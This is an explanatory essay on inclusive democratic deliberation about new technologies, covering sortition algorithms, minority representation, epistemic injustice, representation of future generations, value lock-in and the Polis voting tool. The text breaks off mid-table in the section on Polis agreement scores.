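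Song has a good argument against merging two countries' electorates, but it doesn't show that the neighbours should have no say about the mosquitoes. A joint assembly for that one decision would need much less solidarity than a joint welfare state. Most citizens' assemblies still stay within local, regional or national borders, according to *Lessons from the Democratic Odyssey* (2026). In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies complains that international forums on AI have excluded much of the globe, and proposes a permanent channel to feed public deliberations from around the world into them. People not yet born can't take part in any of these arrangements, so they need some other kind of protection.

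### Filling the seats by lottery

Even one country has too many people to meet in a room, so citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery, a method called *sortition*. In an ideal lottery, everyone has the same chance of being chosen, and the panel roughly resembles the population.

Real lotteries have two stages. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes organisers first inviting thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom typically only 2 to 5 per cent volunteer. Some groups, commonly graduates, volunteer more readily than others. The organisers then draw the panel from the volunteers under *quotas*, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members with a given feature. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and other features relevant to the topic.

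Suppose that the organisers write to 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 are graduates, and that 210 graduates and 90 non-graduates volunteer. Graduates are 40 per cent of the population but 70 per cent of the volunteers. To match the population, a panel of 30 needs 12 graduates and 18 non-graduates. A graduate who volunteers therefore has a 5.7 per cent chance of a seat, and a non-graduate who volunteers has a 20 per cent chance.

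Invited graduates and non-graduates have the same chance of ending up on the panel. Twelve of the 4,000 graduates and 18 of the 6,000 non-graduates do, which is 0.3 per cent of each group. The quota looks unfair to graduates because it corrects for their volunteering more often.

Quotas can't correct for differences that nobody records. The 90 non-graduates who volunteered may trust the government more than the 5,910 who didn't, or have more free time, or already care about mosquitoes. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, expresses doubt that quotas make up for such an unrepresentative pool. The organisers could ask volunteers about their trust in government and set a quota for that too, but they can only do this for features they think of and have population figures for. Persuading more people to volunteer would help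 more than adding quotas.

Using several quotas at once can create a different kind of unfairness. Imagine 12 volunteers for a panel of two, which must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Five volunteers are women with degrees and five are men without. The other two are Dan, who has a degree, and Eve, who doesn't. Any of the five women can sit with any of the five men, which gives 25 possible panels, but Dan can sit only with Eve. If the organisers pick one of the 26 panels at random, Dan and Eve each have a 1 in 26 chance of being chosen, while everyone else has a 5 in 26 chance.

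The quotas don't require this. The organisers could give the panel of Dan and Eve a probability of 1/6 and each of the other 25 panels a probability of 1/30. Each of the other ten volunteers is on five of those panels, so their chance is 5/30, and all 12 people have a 1/6 chance of being chosen.

Flanigan and colleagues do the same thing for real panels, where perfect equality is usually impossible. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, finds a set of panels that meet the quotas and assigns each a probability so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of being picked has as high a chance as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on, and draws one panel using those probabilities. Older algorithms picked members one at a time, using rules designed only to avoid breaking a quota later, and did not control each volunteer's chance of being picked.

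The researchers compared LEXIMIN with a widely used older method on data from ten real panels in Europe and North America. In nine of the ten, the older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4 per cent. The least likely volunteer in that pool had at most a 0.03 per cent chance under the older method, and a 2.6 per cent chance under LEXIMIN. Across the ten panels, the least likely volunteer's chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 per cent of the average.

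For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels and picked one by drawing a three-digit number live with lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many panels they were on, so someone on 47 could see that her chance of being selected was 4.7 per cent. A draw like this is much easier to trust than a result from a program nobody can inspect.

This is an improvement, but only for some volunteers. Those whom the older method nearly always passed over had many features that were overrepresented in the pool. LEXIMIN gives them a fair chance of being selected over other volunteers, but it does not help the 95 per cent or more of invited people who never replied.

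### Two seats in a hundred

Suppose that 2 per cent of a population belongs to an ethnic minority living mostly in the marshes where the government wants to release the mosquitoes. A purely random panel of 100 people has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including no one from the minority, a 27 per cent chance of including exactly one member, and a 27 per cent chance of including exactly two. A quota can remove the risk of having none by guaranteeing the minority one or two seats.

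Two seats give the minority its exact share of the votes but may give it little say in the discussion. If the assembly talks in ten groups of ten, at least eight groups will have nobody from the marshes. Two people also can't show how much the minority's members disagree with each other. If 70 per cent of them oppose the release, there is a 49 per cent chance that two randomly chosen members both oppose it, in which case the rest of the assembly may conclude that everyone in the marshes does. If ten were chosen, the chance that all would oppose it is under 3 per cent.

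The obvious remedy is to give the minority ten seats, which can change the result. Suppose everyone from the minority is against the release and 52 per cent of the others are for it. The release passes by 51 votes to 49 with two minority seats but fails by 53 to 47 with ten, although public opinion is the same.

Organisers can avoid this by setting seats and vote weights separately. The minority could have ten seats during the discussions, but in the final vote each of its members would count as 0.2 and everyone else as about 1.09. The release would again pass, by roughly 51 to 49. But people who gave up their weekends might reasonably resent having a fifth of a vote. The assembly could instead skip the final vote and report its reasons and disagreements, with the number of people on each side.

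The strongest case for giving a small group extra seats is that other members can't learn from people they never meet, and this holds regardless of how much the group has at stake. Extra votes need a different justification. Being few isn't enough, because that would also justify extra votes for yacht owners. Having more at stake may be enough, as the proportional version of the all-affected principle implies.

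Small numbers become a worse problem when disadvantages overlap. If one in ten members of the minority is disabled, disabled members of the minority make up 0.2 per cent of the population, and a random panel of 100 has only about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one. Separate quotas may not help, because a panel can meet its quotas of 50 women and ten disabled people without including any disabled women. If organisers set a quota for every combination, they would soon have more quotas than seats.

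### What people need in order to take part

*Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (CORDIS, 2026) describes a 2026 policy brief from EU-CIEMBLY, a research project funded by the European Union. The brief warns that assemblies may reinforce existing power structures if they seek diversity without considering how race, gender, class, disability and migration status combine. For example, a migrant woman who uses a wheelchair may face barriers that neither a programme for migrants nor a programme for disabled people would remove. The brief's eight recommendations include working on inclusion continuously instead of only at recruitment, providing childcare, transport and digital training, and regularly checking whether participants need something different. The brief also calls for lasting funding for civil society groups that work with people who face several disadvantages.

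Lopes's *EU-CIEMBLY Project* describes three assemblies about housing in which the project is testing its ideas. In Colchester, England, local communities helped design the assembly. In Cyprus, the organisers changed how they recruited people and what the assembly discussed. The third, planned for November 2026 online, will bring together people deeply affected by housing problems to deliberate among themselves, as an alternative to adding seats for them in a mixed assembly. A separate group lets people compare experiences without first having to explain them to everyone else, but they still have to persuade people who weren't there to accept their conclusions.

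The brief's recommendations are sensible, though the project issued them before the third assembly had met. Each of the three assemblies tests a different approach, but they also differ in place, scale and participants, so comparing them can't show which approach works best.

Some barriers, such as language, are expensive to remove. DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens Assemblies Work* reports that the European Union's citizens' panels provide interpretation in all 24 official languages. That means 552 combinations of speaker's and listener's language. Even this doesn't help someone who is comfortable only in Arabic or Romani. A village meeting about mosquitoes might need just two languages, but it would need them in the briefing papers and over lunch as well as in the formal sessions.

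Payment matters because taking part takes time. Song observes that people with fewer resources have less time for politics, which makes them less motivated to take part. An office worker with free weekends can attend for little or no payment, but a market trader who earns most of her income on Saturdays can't unless the organisers pay her at least what she would lose. A flat payment is simple and treats everyone alike, but it will overpay some people and still exclude others, so organisers may need to add compensation for lost earnings. They should also check that the payment won't reduce anyone's welfare benefits.

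Besides a ramp, disabled participants may need sign language, captions, documents in plain language, a personal assistant, or shorter sessions with more breaks. Moving everything online removes the journey, which helps some disabled people and some parents, but it excludes anyone without a good connection, a private room or confidence with the software. Lending out tablets solves part of this, and letting people choose between attending in person and online solves more, provided that those online can interrupt.

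### Present but not heard

Someone can overcome all these barriers and still have no influence. The political theorist Iris Marion Young called being kept out of a process *external exclusion* and being present but disregarded *internal exclusion*. *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) argues that the idea of internal exclusion changed the theory of deliberation, because theorists had worried about who was present and overlooked how unspoken rules about proper speech can devalue what some participants say.

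Young objected to the usual rule that serious discussion should be calm, general and free of rhetoric. She argued that speakers often use a dispassionate tone to make self-interested claims sound neutral, and that the groups whose speech seems not neutral enough are mostly those with less power. She also thought rhetoric can improve discussion, because a speaker who wants to move an audience has to pay attention to what that audience needs. Young therefore wanted deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and narrative as well as argument, as Jaeger explains in a review of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*. Greeting matters because people are unlikely to be persuaded by someone who won't acknowledge them.

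At a meeting about the mosquitoes, a scientist might present an estimate of the ecological risk, and a fisherman might angrily describe how an earlier spraying programme killed the fish in his pond and nobody came back to look. The assembly can check at least two of his claims, about the fish and about the missing follow-up. A facilitator who treats his story as an emotional interruption loses both. A vivid story can also mislead, since one pond may not be typical. Young advises against judging a claim by the style in which someone makes it, so the fisherman's anger shouldn't count against him, but he should still face questions, however moving his story is.

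Young was also wary of asking participants to set aside their particular loyalties and look only for the common good. Many theorists of deliberation make this demand, as she describes in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*. But if the fisherman sets aside everything particular to people who fish in the marshes, the assembly loses its reason for inviting him.

Prejudice can also cause internal exclusion, whatever the speaker's style. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes speakers who are believed less than they should be because their hearers are prejudiced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge suspects Ripley of involvement in her fiancé Dickie's disappearance, because Ripley has the rings that Dickie told her he would never take off. Dickie's father dismisses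 this as female intuition, and so wrongs Marge and ignores the best evidence he has.

A speaker can be disbelieved without suffering this injustice. Hearers may make an honest mistake, or the speaker may be wrong, as many of the Victorian protesters against vaccination were. A useful test is whether the assembly would have believed the same claim, with the same evidence, from someone else. Prejudice can also operate before anyone speaks, when organisers never think to ask certain people what they know.

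Fricker's other kind of injustice, *hermeneutical* injustice, happens when a society lacks the concepts that some people need to make sense of their own experience, because those people have had too little part in shaping the shared vocabulary. Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, a woman who had it might be unable to explain what was wrong, even to people willing to believe her. Her husband and doctor might put it down to her character.

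This is a serious problem for surveys and votes, which record answers only to questions someone has already managed to phrase. It is also likely with new technologies, because nobody has words for their effects at first and the people who build them usually supply the vocabulary. Organisers can help by letting people with similar experiences talk among themselves before the main assembly fixes its agenda, as EU-CIEMBLY plans to do with housing. The project also trains facilitators to value different ways of communicating, notice who holds power in the room and question their own assumptions. This training may stop facilitators from cutting off someone who is searching for a missing concept, though it won't supply the concept.

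### What to do with values that exclude others

An inclusive process will include people who want to exclude others. Suppose an assembly of 100 people must decide who gets a scarce gene therapy at public expense, and 60 of them want to bar immigrants, however ill. The organisers could count those votes like any others, filter them out, or let everyone vote within limits set by a *floor of rights*.

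Counting assembly members' exclusionary opinions respects those members as equals and gives an honest picture of what people think. Organisers who discard opinions they dislike are hardly consulting the public. But votes are counted equally because people are equals, and that principle is hard to reconcile with a result that treats some residents' health as unimportant. It does not justify a majority voting immigrants out of the assembly.

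*Filtering* means removing certain opinions before counting the rest. To identify which ones to remove, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's preferences about what they receive from their preferences about what others receive. He worried that counting the second kind lets people lose out merely because others think less of them. Excluding those preferences works fairly well for consumer choices but badly for values, which are nearly always about other people. It would remove the abolitionists' votes along with the slaveholders'. If organisers remove only hostile opinions, they have to judge motives, and members can disguise hostility towards immigrants, for example, by proposing that patients must have lived in the country for ten years.

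A *floor* limits what the assembly can decide, not what its members can say. The assembly might be free to rank patients by medical need, likely benefit or time on the waiting list, but not by national origin. All 100 members could still argue for whatever they liked and vote on everything above the floor. They would also need rules of conduct, since a member who keeps telling immigrants that they don't belong there is excluding them internally. Young asked participants to listen to all modes of expression that aim at cooperation, which leaves room to stop someone who is only trying to drive others out.

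This is usually the best of the three, because it interferes least with what people may say and doesn't require anyone to know what others are thinking. But it takes the decision about immigrants away from 60 of the 100 members, and they are entitled to ask who had the authority to do that.

Dahl held that the right to vote and freedom of speech, assembly and the press are part of the democratic process itself. The philosopher Joshua Cohen adds freedom of religion and conscience, because a state that suppresses people's deepest convictions denies their standing as equal members. A majority can't appeal to the authority of a fair vote while removing the conditions that make votes fair. These rights are a small set of minimum protections that organisers can adopt without asking anyone's permission.

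The thin floor doesn't guarantee access to the gene therapy, though, because immigrants could have every political right and still be refused treatment. Protecting them requires a thicker floor that includes some social rights, such as the right to health care, and people disagree much more about what belongs in it. For embryo editing, one side would want the floor to protect embryos and the other would want it to protect parents' reproductive choices. Including either protection would decide the main question before the assembly met. Goodin also thinks some things should not be left to a majority, but he leaves open which ones.

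So the organisers shouldn't write the thicker floor themselves. They can borrow it from a constitution or a human rights treaty, which at least predates the dispute and binds more people than the assembly. Existing law can still exclude people, as it did when the American South had constitutions but kept Black citizens from voting. People whom the floor leaves out need a way to challenge it because, as Anderson argues, those who make the rules are badly placed to see whom those rules hurt. Adding a right can also restrict other people, so an assembly can't simply be allowed to add rights and never remove them. A new right for embryos, for example, would take choices away from parents. Where rights conflict like this, the floor has to stay thin, and the assembly has to debate the rest.

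## How can people not yet born be given a say?

People not yet born can't answer a survey, join an assembly or sue. But if a government releases gene drive mosquitoes this year, many of them will live with the mosquitoes. The all-affected principle therefore gives them a claim to a say in the decision, but nobody can honour that claim directly.

People alive today may ignore the interests of people not yet born, but someone alive now could speak up for those interests. People in 2100 may also hold values that nobody holds today, which no spokesperson can report. The best we can do about that is probably to make decisions that later people can change.

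### A seat for the future

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed a method called Future Design, in which some participants in a discussion act as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate for those who will come later. In 2014 Saijo and three colleagues tested the idea on 180 students recruited through Kochi University of Technology in Japan.

The students worked in groups of three, with five groups forming a chain, like successive generations. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced each of the next group's options by 900 yen, to 2,700 and 1,800, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged.

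If every group takes the smaller sum, each gets 2,700, but if every group takes the larger sum, the first gets 3,600, the second 2,700, the third 1,800 and so on. The first group therefore gains when everyone is selfish, the second breaks even, and all the later ones lose. Later groups can't reward or punish earlier ones, so the only reason to take less is concern for whoever comes next.

In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of the groups that followed. This stand-in was still paid from the present group's money. Groups with a stand-in took the smaller, sustainable sum 21 times out of 35 (60 per cent), and groups without one took it 7 times out of 25 (28 per cent).

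The stand-ins seem to have persuaded people. In groups with a stand-in, 54 per cent of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable sum, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without one. The effect was concentrated in groups where a questionnaire classed at least one member as not especially concerned for others. When all three members were classed as concerned for others, about half the groups chose the sustainable sum, with or without a stand-in.

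The result is promising, but the experiment was small. Each group could see its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Participants could also see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room. The researchers warn that Japanese students taking instructions from professors may have felt pressure to play the part well.

One seat in three is also a large share, and the researchers expect the effect to depend on its size. The right share is hard to determine. If everyone who will ever live counted equally, the stand-ins for future people would outvote the living on everything.

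### Planning a town from 2060

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the method on a real plan. According to slides from the Tokyo Foundation (2019), people there met six times over half a year in fiscal 2015 to plan for 2060. Some spoke for the present generation, others took the role of residents in 2060, and the two groups negotiated an agreement. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a first attempt to reconcile conflicts between generations through public participation.

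FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, reports that people who take the perspective of 2060 recommend significantly more transformative plans. It also says the method led Yahaba to set up a Future Strategy Office.

A more transformative plan isn't necessarily better for the people who will live with it, since it can also commit a town to a bigger mistake. In the Kochi experiment everyone knew that the later groups wanted more yen, but in Yahaba the participants had to imagine what people in 2060 would want, and nobody can check their answer until then.

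### A guardian with few powers

In Wales, the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* makes an official, the Future Generations Commissioner, "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". The commissioner can advise public bodies, carry out research, and review whether a body is taking account of the long-term effects of its actions. During a review, the body must normally hand over the information the commissioner asks for. It must then take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to or decides on another course. If it doesn't follow them, it must publish its reasons.

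So the commissioner can make a public body explain itself but can't make it change. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, used the review power twice. Senedd Research's *Back to the Future Generations Commissioner* describes her 2020 review of purchasing by nine public bodies and a later review of how the Welsh Government itself works. As of March 2026, nobody had used the power since, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee. Howe's successor, Derek Walker, told the committee that it was "not a strong power" but the strongest he had, and a Welsh think tank said it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything.

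Walker will serve until 2030 and is independent, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). But Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, and an accounting rule stops him from saving up to pay for reviews. The committee wants the next government to consider having parliament appoint and fund the commissioner, and letting the commissioner challenge public bodies in court. Some health and local government bodies prefer the present arrangement because they fear that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking.

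The Act's best-known success came in 2019, when Wales's First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1.6 billion and crossed protected wetlands. In *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, Emily Price quotes Walker giving the Act part of the credit. But Drakeford had his own reasons, including damage to wildlife that he judged irreversible, so it's hard to say how much the Act contributed.

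Stephen Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that Walker has since called for Wales to stop approving new AI data centres until there is national guidance on them. In a poll Walker commissioned, 66 per cent of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' use of resources such as water and energy. He can press ministers to agree to a pause, but he can't order one. He also has no direct power over the companies that want to build the centres, because the Act's duties fall on public bodies.

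Unlike the commissioner, someone standing in for future people in a Future Design exercise has a seat in the group that decides. But the commissioner's role continues after the meeting ends, and the commissioner must publish a report before each Welsh general election on how public bodies should improve.

### Do stand-ins just repeat present values?

The Newport road also shows how easily people can attribute their own views to future generations, who can't contradict them. Walker says that cancelling the road protected habitats and spared future generations huge costs. A supporter of the road could reply that future generations will want jobs and a quick way to get to work.

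The same thing could have happened with earlier technologies. According to a CORDIS summary of a European research project, engineers designed many of today's energy and transport systems before sustainability was a central value. If a town in 1955 had asked some residents to speak for the people of 2000, they might well have sincerely demanded cheap coal and wider roads.

Another obstacle is that people find it hard to imagine a world in which different moral rules hold, a difficulty philosophers call *imaginative resistance*. In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher accepts that this makes the task harder but denies that the task is impossible. Historians and anthropologists regularly describe moral outlooks they don't share. But describing an outlook is easier than feeling its appeal, and a good advocate probably needs to do some of both.

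The objection therefore holds for values but is much weaker for basic interests. Whatever people in 2100 believe, they will almost certainly want drinkable water, working medicines and some freedom to run their own lives. A stand-in can defend those interests without knowing anything else about the people who will hold them. The Welsh commissioner's duty is well worded because it protects future people's *ability* to meet their needs without listing them.

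A stand-in is much less useful on a question like genetic enhancement, which later generations might either accept or reject. An organiser could appoint several stand-ins and ask each to imagine a different change in values. If they all object to the same proposal, that is a better reason for caution than one person's guess about the future.

### How values might change

Danaher thinks researchers should study such changes systematically. He calls this *axiological futurism*, "the systematic and explicit inquiry into the axiological possibility space" of future civilisations. An *axiology* is an account of what is good and bad, who counts morally, how goods rank, and what attitude to take towards them. The possibility space is the set of axiologies a society might hold.

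Danaher describes three ways an axiology can change. People may add or remove a good, as when many industrial societies stopped regarding sex before marriage as bad. They may extend moral concern to more or fewer beings, as when they came to reject slavery. Or they may rank the same goods differently. New ideas cause some of these changes and new material conditions cause others, and he expects each to contribute to the other.

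He aims to map several possible futures and plan for them rather than predict which changes will happen, because forecasters who commit to one future tend to be wrong. He thinks writers working alone are especially prone to following a single technology to a single conclusion, so he recommends collective intelligence methods, in which a mixed group generates ideas, criticises them, and then agrees on a joint result. He suggests mock constitutional conventions in which groups draft and debate rival sets of future values.

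Collective intelligence also appears in the map itself. Danaher borrows from the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the way a society captures energy shapes its values. Farming societies, for example, relied on heavy manual labour and came to justify inequality. Danaher puts intelligence, the capacity to solve problems, in the place of energy. He describes three simplified societies, each relying on one form of it:

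| Main form of intelligence | Supporting technologies | Values it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Tools, cognitive enhancers, genetic engineering | Self-determination, responsibility, moral equality |
| Collective | Communication networks | Solidarity, cohesion, common ownership |
| Artificial | AI and robotics | Leisure, recreation, abundance |

Real societies mix these forms, and Danaher pictures them as points inside a triangle. He calls the model informed speculation and admits that it is too simple because it has only one driver of change. It could also easily be wrong in places. For example, an authoritarian state might use genetic engineering to make its citizens more obedient, which would not promote self-determination.

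If anything like the model is true, the technologies we choose will help form the values of the people who later judge our choice. A society that has handed its problem-solving to machines may prize leisure and be content, but its contentment would be weak evidence that we chose well.

### Designing for values that change

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, starts from a more practical version of the problem. Engineers may build a device around today's values, and those values may change while people are still using it. *Design for value change* (2018), his first paper on the subject, proposed a classification of such changes and some technical features that could help. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, a commentary he co-wrote, give examples of five kinds of change:

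- A new value emerges, as sustainability did in energy technology.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology, as health did to wind turbines when neighbours suffered from the noise.
- Priorities shift, as when car designers began to give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists as well as to the people inside.
- A value takes on a different meaning. Privacy once meant mainly a room of one's own, and now it often means control of personal data.
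- The requirements become more specific, as when the European Union outlawed battery cages for the sake of animal welfare.

They recommend that designers try to anticipate changes in values, test a technology on a small scale before a large launch that would be hard to reverse, and keep monitoring and redesigning it throughout its life. Two researchers have already built scenarios of changing values for gene drive organisms. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, shows why trials matter. People felt it intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording, but they discovered this only when others wore it near them.

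Designers can also make technology easier to live with if values change. People can alter an *adaptable* product, for example by changing software settings. A product that is *flexible in use* can serve different aims without alteration, like a thermostat that people can set by hand. A *value-robust* design still works acceptably if people come to rank or interpret their values differently.

Van Der Weij and colleagues describe value robustness in two ways that can conflict. They want a design to be "good enough" under different sets of values, but they also tell designers to choose the option that scores best on average. Suppose one gene drive spreads indefinitely and another dies out after some generations, and we score each out of 10 under three sets of values that people might hold in 2060. The spreading version gets 10, 9 and 0, and the other gets 6, 6 and 6. The spreading version wins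 on average, 6.3 to 6, but fails under the third set of values. If later generations can't undo a choice, being good enough under every set of values seems the better test.

Even this test depends on which sets of values the designers think of. A design can also be too robust in the ordinary engineering sense, because making it keep working in all conditions may make it harder to change. For example, a gene drive that always persists is technically excellent but leaves the next generation very little choice.

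### The case against lock-in

*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values has become very hard to revise. A constitution that forbids amendment could cause it, and so could a dictatorship that never loses power or a technology that makes people unable or unwilling to object.

William MacAskill argues against locking in values in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Every known past society accepted things we now consider terrible, so we are probably making serious moral mistakes too, and we can't tell which of our convictions are wrong. Societies corrected some earlier mistakes because dissenters could still argue, organise and win. Lock-in would remove that chance, and our mistakes would keep doing harm for as long as it lasted.

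This argument works only if values can be mistaken, or at least if people would revise them on reflection. Someone who is sure that present values are correct could draw the opposite conclusion. Danaher notes that such a person also has a reason to study how values change, which is to protect the present ones.

MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then take a long time to work out what is worth pursuing before doing anything irreversible on a grand scale. Ordinary life would go on in the meantime. Learning is usually most useful before an irreversible step, because what we learn afterwards can't change it.

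### What waiting costs

Delay also harms people, because those who die while others reflect gain nothing from a wiser decision later. Malaria, for example, kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa.

Waiting is worthwhile when it avoids more expected harm than the delay causes. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that releasing a gene drive will turn out well by the standards people later hold, which we value at +100, and a 30 per cent chance that it will turn out badly, at −150. Releasing it now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. Suppose instead that ten years of small trials would reveal which it is. We would then release it only in the good case, so waiting is worth 70 minus the loss from the delay. If that loss is 20, waiting is worth 50 and is the better choice, but if it is 60, waiting is worth only 10 and we should release now. The two options are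 equal when the loss is 45, which is the expected harm that waiting avoids (0.3 × 150).

All this assumes that we learn something by waiting. If the ten years bring no new evidence or arguments, the delay is pure loss. That is a serious problem for a period of reflection spent mostly talking, since people often find out what they think of a technology by living with it, as they did with Google Glass. Small, reversible trials are usually a better use of the time than a complete halt.

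The economist Robin Hanson objects that holding back major change everywhere during a long reflection would require something close to a world government, which might never declare the reflection finished. The people in charge would also be well placed to steer its conclusions, so the reflection could produce the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

A narrow pause with a definite end is less dangerous. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Most of the work resumed after a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following year. Very few people outside science took part, but the pause did not require anyone to control the world. Walker's proposed pause on data centres also has a stated end, the publication of national guidance, although that could take years.

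### Are some values worth fixing?

Hardly anyone wants to keep the ban on slavery under review. If a society has learned something through terrible suffering, it seems reckless to let the next majority reverse it, and a promise to reconsider in ten years is not enough protection for people who might be enslaved.

But the same device can protect bad values just as well, and it has protected slavery. The original US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prohibited amending that clause until then. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred later amendments from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it.

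Even the ban on slavery was incomplete. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 abolished slavery "except as a punishment for crime", and Southern states used the exception to lease out convicts, most of them Black, as forced labour. Making the amendment's exact wording permanent would also have preserved this exception.

A sensible compromise is to make such protections hard to weaken but possible to improve. The best candidates to make nearly permanent are the political rights in the thin floor, which keep it possible to correct mistakes, and a ban on slavery, since enslaved people can't take part in revising anything. MacAskill accepts that preventing a wider lock-in may require locking in some institutions. Choosing which protections to entrench is still a value judgement, and someone who cares more about order than about correcting mistakes could reject this choice.

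### Review dates, reversible steps and amendment rules

The most direct way to give unborn people a say is to schedule another decision for when they are alive. Thomas Jefferson suggested something like this to James Madison in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that constant revision would make government unstable, and that later generations benefit from what earlier ones borrow and build.

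Jefferson's rule is too drastic for a whole legal system, but it suits a licence for one technology. A government could permit germline editing for 20 years, after which the permission would lapse unless parliament renewed it. By then some voters would have been born after the permission began, and a few might have edited genes themselves. The default matters because supporters would have to make their case again to keep the permission, whereas a review that only invites comments lets the original decision continue.

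Reviews shouldn't be too frequent. The Vale of Glamorgan council told the Senedd committee that preparing assessments and plans takes nearly half of each five-year cycle under the Welsh Act. Walker opposes constantly revising the national indicators, which measure progress, because "we'll just keep moving the goalposts". Widely spaced reviews would avoid both problems, but serious new evidence, such as an unexpected health effect, should be able to trigger an earlier one.

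A review achieves little if nobody can act on it. Mosquitoes carrying a gene drive can keep breeding after its licence expires. Developers should therefore have to show before launch how they would withdraw the technology, how long that would take and who would pay. For a gene drive, they could begin on an isolated island with a version designed to die out, and keep a breeding stock of unaltered mosquitoes. Embryo editing can't be reversed for the child, so a country that allowed it could begin with very few cases and severe diseases, and offer to follow the children's health for life. Starting with few cases would limit how many people a mistake could harm, but it would not give those children a choice.

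Finally, permanent changes should be harder to approve than reversible ones. A two-thirds rule lets just over a third of voters block a change, which helps prevent a hasty irreversible release but also makes it harder to stop a harmful one. A country could therefore require a two-thirds vote to authorise a gene drive but only a simple majority to suspend it. It could also copy Sweden, where parliament normally amends the constitution by voting twice with a general election in between. For an irreversible technology, the gap could be long enough for people who were children at the first vote to take part in the second.

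## How can thousands of people find points of agreement?

A panel of 100 people can spend a weekend listening to one another. If 10,000 people each wrote 100 words about gene drive mosquitoes, they would produce a million words, and hardly anyone would read what the others had written. A large group needs a way to find out where its members agree without everyone talking to everyone else. One way is to have people vote on one another's short statements. More recently, researchers have used language models to summarise opinions, draft common positions and argue on people's behalf.

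### How Polis draws a map of opinion

The best-known tool for voting on statements is Polis, open-source software from a US non-profit, the Computational Democracy Project. A German political movement has used it with more than 33,000 participants, and an AI company used it when drafting a constitution for an AI model.

Suppose a government uses Polis to ask 1,000 people about releasing the mosquitoes. The *convener*, the organisation in charge, writes some opening statements, such as "The first release should be on an isolated island". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's, which makes it hard to start an argument.

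Few people vote on everything, so the software chooses what each person sees next. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined its code and data from 119 conversations. The software normally favours statements that are new, that separate the groups, or that people agree with. If two statements separate the groups equally well, one with ten agree votes gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagree votes. A statement that most early voters reject may therefore rarely be shown again, even if a minority cares strongly about it.

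The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. The software fills each gap with the average vote for that statement. For example, if 80 people agreed and 20 disagreed, everyone who hasn't voted on the statement gets 0.6.

With two statements, we could plot each person as a point on a sheet of paper. With 200 statements we would need 200 dimensions, so Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce them to two. This method finds the direction in which people's votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and uses these as the axes of a map. It works well when votes go together. If nearly everyone who supports a release also supports field trials and opposes a ban, one axis can represent all three votes. Grossi (2026) points out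 in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that the method was not designed for yes-or-no data.

Finally, the software sorts the people on the map into groups. In outline, it picks a starting centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. It tries between two and five groups, never just one, so it will divide people even if there are no real camps.

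### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis then gives each statement a score, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines as follows:

score = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes + 1) / (total votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates how likely a member of that group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from counting too much. A group with no votes gets 1/2, and a group with a single agree vote gets 2/3 instead of 1.

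Suppose our 1,000 participants form a group of 900 and a group of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, of 900 | Agree, of 100 | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start on an isolated island | 720 | 70 | 790 | 0.56 |
| Release everywhere this year | 855 | 20 | 875 | 0.20 |

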